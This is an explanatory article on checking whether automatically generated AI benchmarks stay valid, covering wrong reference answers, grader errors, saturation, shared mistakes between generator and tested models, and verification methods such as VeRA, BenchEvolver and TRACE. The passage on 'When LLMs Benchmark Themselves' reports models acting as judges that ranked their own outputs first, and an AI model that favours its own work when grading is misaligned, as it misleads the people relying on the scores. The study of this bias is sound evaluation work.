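# Checking whether automatically generated benchmarks stay valid: reference answers, graders and the separation of models over successive rounds

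## How benchmarks are generated and what can go wrong with them

A benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. Every model gets the same questions or tasks under the same conditions, and a fixed rule turns its responses into a score. Researchers use the scores to measure progress, and companies use them to decide which model to deploy.

People still write many benchmarks, but language models and computer programs now write a large part of them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences up to 2024. Of these, 43.3% contained items that the authors wrote by hand and 31.2% contained items that a language model generated. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), an automated agent wrote the 6,000 questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, using academic and industry sources.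 A revised version of AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the Intelligence Index, a prominent composite ranking from the firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

### One item, from generation to score

In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate their method with a very easy question: if Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob, how many remain? From this existing question, called the seed item, a language model writes a template with open slots (someone has *n* apples and gives *k* of them to someone else), a rule for filling the slots (*k* is above zero and below *n*, *n* is below 100, and the two names differ) and a short program that returns *n* − *k*. New questions then take almost no work to produce. If *n* = 23 and *k* = 9 are drawn, for example, the new question is how many of her 23 apples Maya has left after she gives 9 to Tom, and the program returns 14.

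An item is the question together with whatever is needed to grade it. The stored 14 is the item's reference answer, or key. The generator is whatever produced the item, here a language model and the program it wrote.

A model under test now responds, perhaps with "Maya has 14 apples left". The grader picks out the number, compares it with the key and records a pass or a fail. Other graders run a set of software tests on the response, or ask a second language model for a verdict; a language model in this role is a judge. The score is the percentage of passes. Since a model can respond differently each time, Cheng and colleagues put every item to every model five times and average:

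score = 100 × (number of passes) ÷ (5 × number of items)

The formula counts responses that the grader passed. These are the correct responses only if the key and the grader are both sound.

Before anyone relies on the item, its builder can also check it with a panel, a set of models that all attempt it. If one model in a panel of ten fails the apple question, the question's difficulty is 10%.

### Where items come from

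Generators differ mainly in their starting material, which matters because the reference answers usually come from it too. Some start from documents. *YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) has several language models read passages, write questions and answers, and quote the text that supports each answer. A program then drops the items whose quotations do not match the passage closely enough.

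Other methods ask a model to reword or extend seed items. *BenchEvolver* (2026) argues that much of this rewriting changes the wording but not the underlying solution. Program templates, as in the apple example, use code to compute a new answer for each generated item. *BenchEvolver* starts with the reference solution to a coding problem, changes the program until the old approach no longer suffices, and derives the new problem statement and tests from the changed program.

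A company can also turn its own past code changes into benchmark items. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent (a model that works with tools over many steps) the title and summary of a change that Meta engineers had already made, and the code from before the change. It then grades the agent's attempt using tests that came with the change, or has a judge compare the attempt with what the engineers did.

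The remaining method searches for topics that models find hard. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, gave an early example of treating generation as an optimisation problem. They expressed what they wanted from a test as numbers and let a program look for the topic with the best total. For each topic the calculation starts from the accuracies of all the available models on its questions:

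- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model.
- Separability is the average distance of the accuracies from their mean. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the difficulty is 0.10 and the separability about 0.067.
- Novelty is 1 minus a rank correlation. It compares the models' actual accuracies with those that a linear regression predicts from existing benchmarks, so it is high when a topic reorders the models.

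The program maximises novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability, with β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 10 to bring the terms to a similar scale. It considers only topics of some importance. In history, economics and science, a topic qualifies if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views.

GPT-4 proposes five topics at a time and writes 50 questions on each. It can consult Wikipedia articles or use mathematical software, which the tested models cannot, so it can write questions too hard for it to answer unaided. One model then answers the questions, and the program adds its accuracies to the prompt for the next five proposals, which therefore tend to favor topics like those where the model did badly. After eight cycles, the program applies the full formula and keeps the topic that scores best. A run costs about $15.

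On history, the best model got 44% of the generated questions wrong, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. The search also found weaknesses that older tests had not revealed. For example, Gemini Pro ranked sixth on average in economics but sixteenth on questions about Fordism. But the generated multilingual questions were much easier than the human-written set, and the models' accuracies in mathematics were closer together.

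### Three properties to check

A generated benchmark needs correct reference answers, a reliable grader and the ability to separate stronger models from weaker ones. It can run without errors and still lack all three. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents build software benchmarks from plain-language specifications, and 189 of the 196 finished items worked from end to end. They add that validity beyond execution still needs checking.

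Suppose Maya buys 6 more apples after she gives 9 away, so she now has 20. If the generator adds the purchase to the question but leaves it out of the answer program, the key stays at 14. Every model that does the sum correctly then fails, while a model that overlooks the purchase passes. Real errors are usually less obvious. Experts who audited the harder variants in *VeRA* found answer programs that mishandled boundary cases, and questions that could be read in two ways although the program computed only one answer. Crowd workers who checked the *AutoBencher* items put the error rate at 5% overall, with 3% in mathematics and economics and about 7% in history and science. Li and colleagues point out that human-written datasets have error rates of 1–5%. Wrong keys are an added concern when a generator searches for difficult items, because an item with a wrong key looks hard.

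A grader can make mistakes even when the key is correct. One *AutoBencher* item asks for the probability of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin, and gives 0.08333 as the key. A grader that compares characters would reject the exact answer, 1/12. This error is a false reject; passing a wrong response is a false accept. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks they reviewed used exact matching for at least some of their scoring, so the risk is common.

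Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grading fault in CORE-Bench, a human-written test of whether agents can reproduce published scientific results from their code. The grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%, then 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and gave the model less restrictive software to work in. The grader accounts for only part of that rise, but the first score badly understated the model's ability.

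An item cannot separate models if they all pass it. The apple item has a perfect key and is trivial to grade, but it adds the same amount to every current model's score, so its discrimination, the strength of the link between success on an item and overall ability, is zero. The same can happen to a whole benchmark. Li and colleagues report that ChatGPT scored above 97% on LM-Examiner, an earlier generated test, and about 60% on their own. *BenchEvolver* reports scores above 99% for the strongest models on the easy part of LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems.

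### Why benchmarks need renewal, and why people cannot check every item

New benchmarks "get created and solved with clockwork regularity", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). One reason to replace them is that items leak into training data, and a model that has seen an item may remember the answer instead of working it out. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes such a leak in a test built from real bug reports in open-source projects. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement.

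The other reason is saturation, when the strongest models score so near the ceiling that their scores no longer differ usefully. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks and found it high or very high in 29. They call it stagnation instead when the top models are indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling, in which case the same items may still separate better models. Keeping the items secret did not seem to protect against saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure.

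Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task. Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that builders often retire saturated tests too soon, since these tests can still show how efficient and reliable models are. However, they are of little further use for ranking the strongest models by accuracy.

Each time a benchmark is renewed, there are more items to check. Bean and colleagues advise builders to verify the quality of all items, especially in large or automatically generated sets. The figures in *YourBench* show that this is far from practicable with people alone. Twenty trained annotators judged 2,000 questions, with three ratings for each, but the published collection holds more than 150,000. Checking them all to the same standard would take some 450,000 ratings. The annotators found about 85% of their sample valid, meaning clear,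 sensible and answerable from the source. If that rate holds throughout, more than 20,000 questions in the collection are faulty, and rating a sample does not identify them all.

More difficult items also need checkers who are harder to find. Cheng and colleagues used six auditors with doctoral-level training to solve competition mathematics. Shahidi and colleagues write that teams with benchmarks built from their own code often skip checking by hand because it takes so much work.

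### Why passing once is not enough

The three properties do not last equally well. A correct reference answer, such as Maya's 14, will stay correct. A grader, however, has been shown to work only on the kinds of response it has already scored, and new models produce new kinds. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The customer got a better result than the task's designers had planned for, but the attempt was scored as a failure. Separation lasts the least well because it depends on which models are tested.

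Replacing the items also makes scores harder to compare over time. Each version of a regenerated benchmark is a round, and the items, generator, grader and tested models can all change between rounds. Suppose a developer's model scores 80% in one round and its successor scores 74% in the next. The successor may be worse, or it may be better but have faced harder items, more wrong reference answers or a stricter grader.

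The choice of generator or judge can easily have a larger effect than the differences between models. In *BenchEvolver*, the share of valid items ranged from 89.9% to 97.7%, depending on which of three models generated them for the same panel. Shahidi and colleagues found that a judge from a different model family gave scores about 11.5 points higher but ranked the agents in the same order.

Artificial Analysis made a change of this sort to its Intelligence Index on October 27, 2026, when it added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come out the week before and taken fourth place, 3 points behind the leader. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reported that Kimi lost fourth place after the revision and that its gap to the leader grew to 12 points. It is less clear why the gap grew. The old index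 may have compressed the leading models' scores near its ceiling, the new tests may cover subjects in which Kimi is weak, or the older public items may have inflated its score.

Running the same models on both versions removes one unknown. When Artificial Analysis did this for AA-Omniscience, scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median drop was 0.6, so some models must have lost far more than most. This comparison still can't separate the effects of the different changes, because the revision removed saturated and public questions, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Removing easy questions lowers nearly every model's score, and removing public ones lowers the scores of models that had seen them. Correcting an answer key raises the scores of models that had answered correctly.

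## How wrong answers and grading errors distort scores

Wrong reference answers and unreliable graders usually lower the scores of good models. They also narrow the gaps between models and sometimes rank a weaker model above a stronger one. The ranking is most likely to be wrong when a tested model makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the reference answers.

### From true accuracy to observed score

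Suppose a model responds correctly to a share *p* of the items, and a share *e* of the keys are wrong. Its response can match the key in two ways:

- Both are right, which happens on (1 − *e*)*p* of the items.
- Both are wrong in the same way. If *m* is the chance that a wrong response matches a wrong key, this happens on *e*(1 − *p*)*m* of the items.

Together these give the match rate:

*q* = (1 − *e*)*p* + *e*(1 − *p*)*m*

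The grader then adds errors of its own. If it passes a share *s* of the responses that match the key and a share *f* of the others, then

observed score = *sq* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)*q*

When one model's score is subtracted from another's, the lone *f* cancels and the rest simplifies to

observed gap = (*s* − *f*) × (1 − *e*(1 + *m*)) × true gap

Say that 10% of the keys are wrong, a quarter of wrong responses to those items match the key, and the grader passes 95% of matching responses and 5% of the others. Two models with true accuracies of 90% and 80% then come out as follows:

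| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Responses that match the key | 81.25% | 72.5% | 8.75 points |
| Observed score | 78.13% | 70.25% | about 7.9 points |

Wrong reference answers lower model A's score more than model B's, because model A gives more correct answers that are then marked wrong. Even a model that made no mistakes would score only 86%.

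### Why the same errors matter more as models improve

Suppose a benchmark has 2,000 items and 5% of them (100 items) have wrong keys. Assume for simplicity that the grader is perfect and that no wrong response happens to match a wrong key. Every model fails those 100 items. A model with a true accuracy of 70% also fails 570 of the 1,900 items with correct keys, so wrong keys account for 15% of its failures. A model with 95% accuracy fails only 95 of the 1,900, and wrong keys account for 51% of its failures. At 99% accuracy, it fails 19, and the share rises to 84%.

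A benchmark built from items that strong models fail will contain many faulty items. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studied image benchmarks whose builders had picked images that models got wrong. For the best of 103 models, about 51% of the errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. When the researchers also accepted a second set of labels, that model's score rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. The true effect may be larger, because their automated judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator found.

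Generated items show signs of the same problem. *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchMaker, a method in which the generator checks each step of its work. The generator also attempts its own question several times, and if its most common answer conflicts with the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two. With these checks, the tested models' average error rate on the hardest mathematics items fell from 54.8% to 43.4%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong keys had probably inflated the error rate. But the checks may also have steered the generator toward easier questions.

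### When errors leave the ranking intact

In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini write 57,750 engineering questions and answers. They tested seven models on a tenth of the questions, and three judges from different companies compared the responses with the reference answers on a five-point scale. No engineer had verified the reference answers. Naser and colleagues argue that the benchmark measures relative performance, and that "systematic errors in reference answers affect all models equally" and so do not distort rankings.

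Taken literally, this is wrong even in the simple calculation above, where wrong keys lower model A's score by 8.75 points and model B's by 7.5. But the models stay in the same order, which is what matters for a ranking. The order would reverse only if *e* exceeded 1/(1 + *m*), which here means more than 80% of the keys being wrong. Chance can still reorder models whose scores are close.

Some evidence supports this more modest version of the argument. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, the rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau of 0.90, where 1 means an identical order. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety and cultural sensitivity across countries, examined grading errors instead. It ran 1,000 simulations in which the judges' verdicts were flipped at random, at rates based on how often the judges had disagreed with other labels. The average rank correlation with the original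 order stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. The paper adds that this does not rule out systematic bias.

Random flips affect all models equally. The formula for the gap likewise assumes that *m*, *s* and *f* are the same for every model, and that each model is as accurate on broken items as on sound ones.

### When a model shares the generator's mistakes

Suppose one generator wrote 100 items and got 10 of the keys wrong, and the grader is perfect.

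Model A has no connection to the generator. It answers 81 of the 90 sound items and 9 of the 10 broken ones correctly, so its true accuracy is 90%. It scores 81 because none of its answers to the broken items, including the one wrong answer, match the key.

Model B comes from the same family as the generator. It correctly answers 78 sound items and 2 broken ones, so its true accuracy is 80%. On the other 8 broken items it makes the same mistake as the generator, so its answers match the incorrect keys and it scores 86%.

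B, the weaker model, now leads by 5 points because it matches 8 more wrong reference answers than A, while A gets 3 more of the sound items right. In general, B overtakes A whenever the first difference is larger than the second. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that matches 40% of them gains 2 points on a rival that matches none, which is enough to change the ranking of models with close scores.

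Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared responses to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models, against 33% for random choice, and 42% of the time on one of 349 models, against about 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Choosing a generator from another company therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

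Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for all the others. Less accurate models scored too high, especially models related to it. More accurate models scored too low, because they got no credit for correct answers where the key was wrong. This matters for a benchmark used for years, since later models may well be better than the model that generated it.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the advantage models have on benchmarks they generated themselves. It divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, and compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on a human-written one. Across seven models, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

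To find out why, they varied the wording, the choice of questions and the answer keys separately. Using a model's own keys with human-written questions was enough to produce most of the effect. Wrong keys accounted for 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The benefit a model gets from its own writing style, a common concern, contributed much less.

Mixing items from several generators greatly reduced the bias. In mathematics, the bias was still 0.100 after the generators had revised each other's wording and reconsidered their keys, but it fell to 0.022 when the researchers combined the benchmarks. It fell because each model shares its generator's mistakes on only a fraction of the combined items, although combining them does not correct any keys.

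These findings weaken the case for the ERI ranking. GPT-5 came first with 4.48 out of 5, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. The same company developed GPT-5, the generator (GPT-5 Mini) and one of the three judges. Naser and colleagues say that the generator, tested models and judges share no training pipeline, but Kim and colleagues list a common developer among the factors linked to shared mistakes. GPT-5 may still have been the best of the seven models, but we cannot tell from the scores alone how much of its lead came from shared errors.

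Naser and colleagues also looked for wrong reference answers by checking where the three strongest models scored badly. They treat the 1.7% of items where these models scored 3 or lower as a bound on the share of wrong answers. The true share could be higher, because if the strongest models repeat the generator's mistake, the judges give them high marks and the check misses the wrong answer.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct in other subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

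A judge can favor particular models in the same way. In the earlier example, models A and B have true accuracies of 90% and 80%. If all the reference answers are correct and the judge passes 95% of each model's correct responses, but passes 5% of A's wrong responses and 50% of B's, both models score 86%.

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write passages for translation and grade all three models' translations. When the results were averaged over four languages, every model ranked itself first. Claude Opus 4 ranked 0.55 places higher on its own benchmark than on the other two, but this advantage shrank to 0.09 places when an unrelated translation metric graded the translations. The effect is probably larger than it would be in a language like French, because most of the languages tested have little training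 data.

### How confident to be that one model is better

Benchmark builders seldom know how many of their reference answers are wrong. Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker items by hand and found 6 faulty ones, 3 with wrong reference answers and 3 with confusing questions. In an appendix, they derive a formula for comparing two models despite such faults.

They assume that a share *K* of the *N* items have random keys, and that on those items both models match the key with the same probability *r*. If *θ* is a model's accuracy on the clean items, its expected score is

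*π* = (1 − *K*)*θ* + *Kr*

For two models *Kr* cancels, so *π*<sub>A</sub> − *π*<sub>B</sub> = (1 − *K*)(*θ*<sub>A</sub> − *θ*<sub>B</sub>). The model with the higher expected score is also the better one on clean items. To judge whether an observed difference could be chance, they divide it by its standard error:

*z* = (*π*<sub>A</sub> − *π*<sub>B</sub>) ÷ √([*π*<sub>A</sub>(1 − *π*<sub>A</sub>) + *π*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *π*<sub>B</sub>)] ÷ *N*)

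Here the *π* values are the observed scores. If the models were equally good, *z* would exceed about 1.64 less than 5% of the time. A builder can use the formula without knowing how many keys are wrong, since *K* does not appear in it.

Yuan and colleagues infer that a certain amount of label noise does not affect the statistical significance of a ranking. This is only partly true. Noise does not produce more false alarms, but it shrinks the difference that the test has to detect. With 100 items and no errors, scores of 90% and 80% give *z* = 2.0, which equally good models would reach about 2% of the time. The observed scores from the table, 78.13% and 70.25%, give *z* = 1.28, which they would reach about 10% of the time. The benchmark would need roughly two and a half times as many items to restore the original *z*. (The formula also treats the two sets of results as independent, although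 both models answer the same items. A paired test would usually detect smaller differences.)

Assuming that *r* is the same for both models is a more serious problem. In the example where model B shares the generator's mistakes, it scores 86% and the stronger model scores 81%. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, *z* is 3.0 in favor of the weaker model. Adding more items from the same generator only strengthens the apparent evidence for the weaker model.

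Label errors can also leave a leaderboard without a clear winner. *SALUS* (2026) modeled their effect on BIRD, a test of turning plain-language questions into database queries. On the development set, the top system could not be distinguished with 95% confidence from any of the next 20. Yet systems with similar development scores kept the same order on the hidden test set far more often than expected by chance. The model of label errors may overstate the uncertainty, or the two sets may contain similar errors that favor the same systems.

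### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems written by expert mathematicians, so its errors did not come from a model under test. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, at first thought few of the problems were faulty. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an original estimate of 7%.

In January 2026, Epoch AI found a grading fault in one of the hardest problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. After regrading, it credited five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 with solving the problem. An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems, according to a May notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After human review, the final figure was 42%. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, also from Epoch AI, lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed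 ones, which left 338 in the version released on June 12, 2026.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed similar. The calculation predicts this pattern for errors that no tested model shares. If every fault had caused correct responses to fail, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version. On the new version, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on the hardest problems.

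Errors in human-written reference answers can also change how models rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected part of BIRD's development set, changed nothing else, and found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after. On three questions, a fine-tuned model called CodeS had passed because it matched the faulty annotations, while a system called CHESS had failed because it did not. The correction reversed both results. Fine-tuning may have taught CodeS the annotators' habits, in which case a model can learn to share the mistakes in a human-written answer key.

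## Checking answers by running code

A reference answer is easier to trust when a program has computed it than when a model has stated it. One question from VeRA, the template method behind the apple example, concerns a regular 12-sided polygon whose corners are each colored green or purple at random. The task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every purple corner to a position that was green. When Cheng and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro this question, it correctly worked through the cases with up to four purple corners but made a mistake at five. A short program can compute the answer by trying all 12 rotations on each of the 4,096 possible colorings.

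A builder can also test a program on an input with a known answer, or compare its output with a second program's. When a model only states an answer, the builder has to check it by solving the item again or asking another model, which may make the same mistake.

*RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of rewriting problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). VarBench, a method that writes a solution program for each problem, had correct answers for 95.1% of its GSM8K items and 87.4% of its MATH items. Two methods that don't write such a program had correct answers for 87–89% of their GSM8K items and 80–81% of their MATH items. But VarBench produced items for only 59% of the MATH problems, perhaps the easier ones. When the comparison was limited to problems for which the researchers' own method also worked, VarBench's lead shrank to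 about 2 points on MATH but grew to about 16 on GSM8K. VarBench's questions were also slightly less likely to be clear and solvable, a problem that running code does not prevent.

Running a program does not show that it answers the question as worded. The program that left out Maya's purchase of 6 apples would run without error and return the wrong answer on every input.

Even a formal proof leaves this gap open, because nothing proves that the formal statement means the same as the English question. In the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, one model rewrites a problem and another translates it into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. A language model compares the Lean statement with the English question three times, and the item goes forward only if the verdict is "consistent" each time. A prover model also writes a proof of the answer, and the item survives only if Lean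 accepts the proof. Human auditors found no wrong answers in a sample of 600 surviving items. The method yielded items for 88% of the GSM8K problems and 59% of the MATH problems, but for very few harder ones.

### One program for a family of items

VeRA uses ordinary programs instead of proofs and adds checks. As in the apple example, a language model (GPT-5 in most of the experiments) writes a specification for each seed item, consisting of a question template, an input generator and an answer program. The answer program also checks that the generated values are allowed.

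One seed comes from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. It describes a triangle by the radius *R* of the circle through its corners, the radius *r* of the circle that fits inside it, and a right angle between two lines, and it asks for the product of two sides. With *O* as the center of the outer circle, *I* as the center of the inner one and *A* as the corner where the two sides meet, the answer program computes

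*OI*² = *R*(*R* − 2*r*)

*IA*² = *R*² − *OI*²

answer = *IA*² + 4*Rr*

The seed has *R* = 13 and *r* = 6, and its known answer is 468. The program computes *OI*² = 13, *IA*² = 156, and then 156 + 312 = 468, so it passes the check. For a new item with *R* = 14 and *r* = 5, it returns 420.

This check tests the program on only one input. In the seed problem about apples, Alice gives away 2 of her 5 apples and keeps 3, so a faulty program that returned *k* + 1, one more than the number given away, would also pass. It would give 10 instead of 14 when Maya gives away 9 of 23. A chance match is much less likely with an answer like 468, but a program can still be right for the seed's values and wrong for others.

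The check also relies on the seed's own answer, so if that answer is wrong, a program can pass only by repeating the mistake. This may have happened in GSM8K, where all 1,319 specifications passed the automatic checks on the first attempt. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both missed 28 of the seed items, which Cheng and colleagues treat as a sign of flawed wording or answers. Both models missed only 10 of the new versions, so most of the flaws were probably in the wording and disappeared when the model rewrote the questions.

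The check against the seed is one of several layers:

| Check | Faults it can find |
|---|---|
| Compile the code and run it on sample inputs | Programs that crash or don't fit together |
| Test the inputs that the generator draws | Forbidden values, or no valid values at all |
| Have a language model read each finished question | Syntax errors, contradictions, ambiguity |
| Run the program on the seed's values (unmodified computations only) | Programs that miss the known answer |
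| Show a judge correct and altered answers (modified computations only) | Answers that the judge cannot tell from wrong ones |
| Have experts solve the finished item | Answers that do not fit the question as worded |

When an automatic check fails, the system reports the error to the model, which tries again, up to 20 times per seed. This was enough for all 60 problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, and for 89 of the 100 problems in Beyond-AIME, a less widely used set that is at least as hard. For the other 11, the system restated the seed instead.

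Experts then solved the AIME and Beyond-AIME items without seeing the code and compared their answers with the program's. They also judged whether each question was clear and still required the same computation as its seed. They accepted all 220 items, of which 209 were new and 11 were the restated seeds. This is strong evidence that the items are valid, although an audit of this size cannot rule out an error rate of one or two percent. The 209 new items came from only 149 programs, so the experts tested each program on one or two inputs. They did not audit the GSM8K items.

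Writing the specifications cost about $100 for all of GSM8K, or 8 cents per problem, and about $11 for each AIME problem. Each further item takes one run of a local program. But if an expert misses a fault in a program, the fault can reappear in any number of later items.

### When there is no known answer

If a change to the seed alters the computation, as when Maya goes on to buy more apples, there is no known answer to reproduce. VeRA then uses a judge, again GPT-5, which receives the new question, the seed's solution and a proposed answer, and decides whether the answer is correct. The judge does this five times in shuffled order, twice with the program's answer and three times with a slightly altered one. The item passes if, in at least four of the five trials, the judge accepts the program's answer or rejects an altered one.

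This mix of trials guards against a judge that always gives the same verdict. A judge that accepts everything is scored as right twice, and one that rejects everything is scored as right three times, so neither passes any item. The rule also catches a program's wrong answer when the judge can solve the problem, because the judge rejects that answer both times and is scored as right in at most three trials, so the item fails.

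Cheng and colleagues calibrated the rule on 50 AIME items that people had also judged. Requiring four right verdicts let through one bad item and turned away three good ones. Requiring all five let through no bad items but turned away fourteen good ones. Occasional slips by the judge would produce such a jump. If the judge is right in each trial with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a good item passes with these probabilities:

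at least four of five: 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 ≈ 0.92

all five: 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

The calibration is weaker evidence about the share of bad items that get through. One miss is 5% of the bad items if 20 of the 50 items were bad, but half of them if only two were.

A more serious concern is that the same model writes the program and judges its answer. If GPT-5 misreads a question the same way both times, the wrong answer passes. Judges can also be unreliable on hard problems. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, to judge 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Only 55.1% of the answers it accepted were correct. A debate among five copies of the model, each with different checking instructions, raised this to 92.5% but used up to 25 calls per answer instead of one. The debate is not yet part of VeRA, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that modified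 items need an expert audit before use.

### Writing the solution before the question

*BenchEvolver* addresses mismatches between program and question by changing the reference solution first and deriving the rest of the item from it. The system runs the changed program to get the expected outputs for the examples and hidden tests. A language model then writes the problem statement around the program. The model is instructed to follow the code wherever its own notes conflict with it, and to state any tie-breaking rule the code uses.

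This order removes one source of error. When the question comes first, the program can get it wrong. When the program comes first, any oddity in it simply becomes part of the problem, provided that the statement describes it. The description can still be wrong or incomplete, so the system checks it in two ways that use only the statement:

- A model writes a brute-force solver, a simple and usually slow program that solves the problem as stated.
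- An output predictor, a language model, reads the statement and works out the outputs for the examples itself.

One of the seed problems asks for the position of the largest value that occurs exactly once in a list. In the harder version, the question is about any chosen stretch of the list, so a single pass over the whole list is no longer enough. Suppose the list is 2, 9, 9, 7 and the stretch is all of it. The 9 occurs twice, so the value is 7 and its position is 4. The three outputs could then compare as follows:

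| Reference solution | Brute-force solver | Output predictor | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | None |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | The brute-force solver overlooked the repeated 9 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | The output predictor overlooked the repeated 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | The reference solution overlooked the repeated 9, or the statement describes a different problem |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | The statement is unclear: the outputs are the position counted from 1, the position counted from 0, and the value itself |

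When the reference solution alone doesn't match the rest, the system can either correct the program or rewrite the problem statement so that it describes what the program computes (here, the position of the largest value, repeated or not). Both repairs give a valid item, but the second gives a much easier one.

The system allows three repairs per candidate and rejects the candidate if the outputs still disagree. It also runs the brute-force solver on the hidden tests and uses any differences to find further faults. The solver may run out of time on large inputs, so this check can miss faults that appear only there. An unclear problem statement will also cause no disagreement if the models all interpret it the same way.

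The test inputs must also be legal. Whatever the reference solution returns for an illegal input becomes an expected output, and a correct program may then fail the test. The prompt for the model that writes the inputs includes a warning that a check that lets illegal ones through "silently corrupts the benchmark".

With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, 97.7% of the accepted problems were valid when the model wrote the solution first, compared with 79.3% when it wrote the statement first. The solution-first method also produced at least one accepted problem for 45 of the 65 seeds, compared with 29 for the statement-first method. Validity fell from 97.7% to 86.2% when the researchers removed the system's memory of earlier successes and failures, so the order of writing may not explain the whole difference.

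A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, checked which problems were valid, so both percentages may be too high if it misses the kinds of error the generator makes. But this would explain the whole gap only if it missed errors far more often in one set than in the other.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method. It had a model write a problem statement, an efficient solution and a brute-force solution, and kept the problem only if the two solutions agreed on every test. Human experts found that 94% of the problems that passed were correct. This suggests that some faulty problems remain even when two programs agree. It does not show that the 97.7% is too high, because the models and problems differ from those in *BenchEvolver*.

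Scientific code often has no brute-force version. For problems derived from SciCode, a collection of research programming tasks, *BenchEvolver* instead has a model solve each task from the statement alone, up to three times. If the best attempt passes fewer than half of the tests, the statement probably leaves out a convention or an assumption, and the system revises it. This check finds incomplete statements, but it cannot establish that the science is right, because it misses any numerical mistake that the model makes in both the reference solution and its later attempt.

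Questions about data allow another kind of check if the builder also generates the data. *SynthCorp* (2026) describes a platform that logs the rules behind its generated data and compares the filters and measures in each answer program with that log. This comparison does not use the language models that wrote the program. The platform discards tasks that fail and labels the others by strength of evidence, from "log-verified" down to "unverified". If a question has several reasonable readings, the generator adds constraints, such as a date range, so that only one remains.

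### Replaying a recorded solution

A single program can't compute the answers to many agent tasks, because the agent has to search the web, open files and combine what it finds. *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the solution-first idea to such tasks with a method called TRACE. An agent starts from an existing task, usually from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, and explores ways to make it harder. It records its reasoning, tool calls and their results at each step, and then writes a question to fit the steps it took.

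One path starts with the name of Taylor Swift's debut album, then leads to the male lead in the video for one of its songs, a television series he starred in, and his own music. The new question gives these links as clues, names no person but Swift, and asks for the title of the actor's debut studio album.

To validate the task, a second agent repeats every tool call and checks that the result supports what the first agent recorded. A language model makes the comparison, because the two results can differ harmlessly in formatting, wording or rounding. The validator then reviews the whole record to check that each step follows from the last and that the question is complete and has only one answer. Its instructions also prohibit "factual simulation", presumably because code that merely prints an invented figure would print the same figure when repeated, and so pass the comparison.

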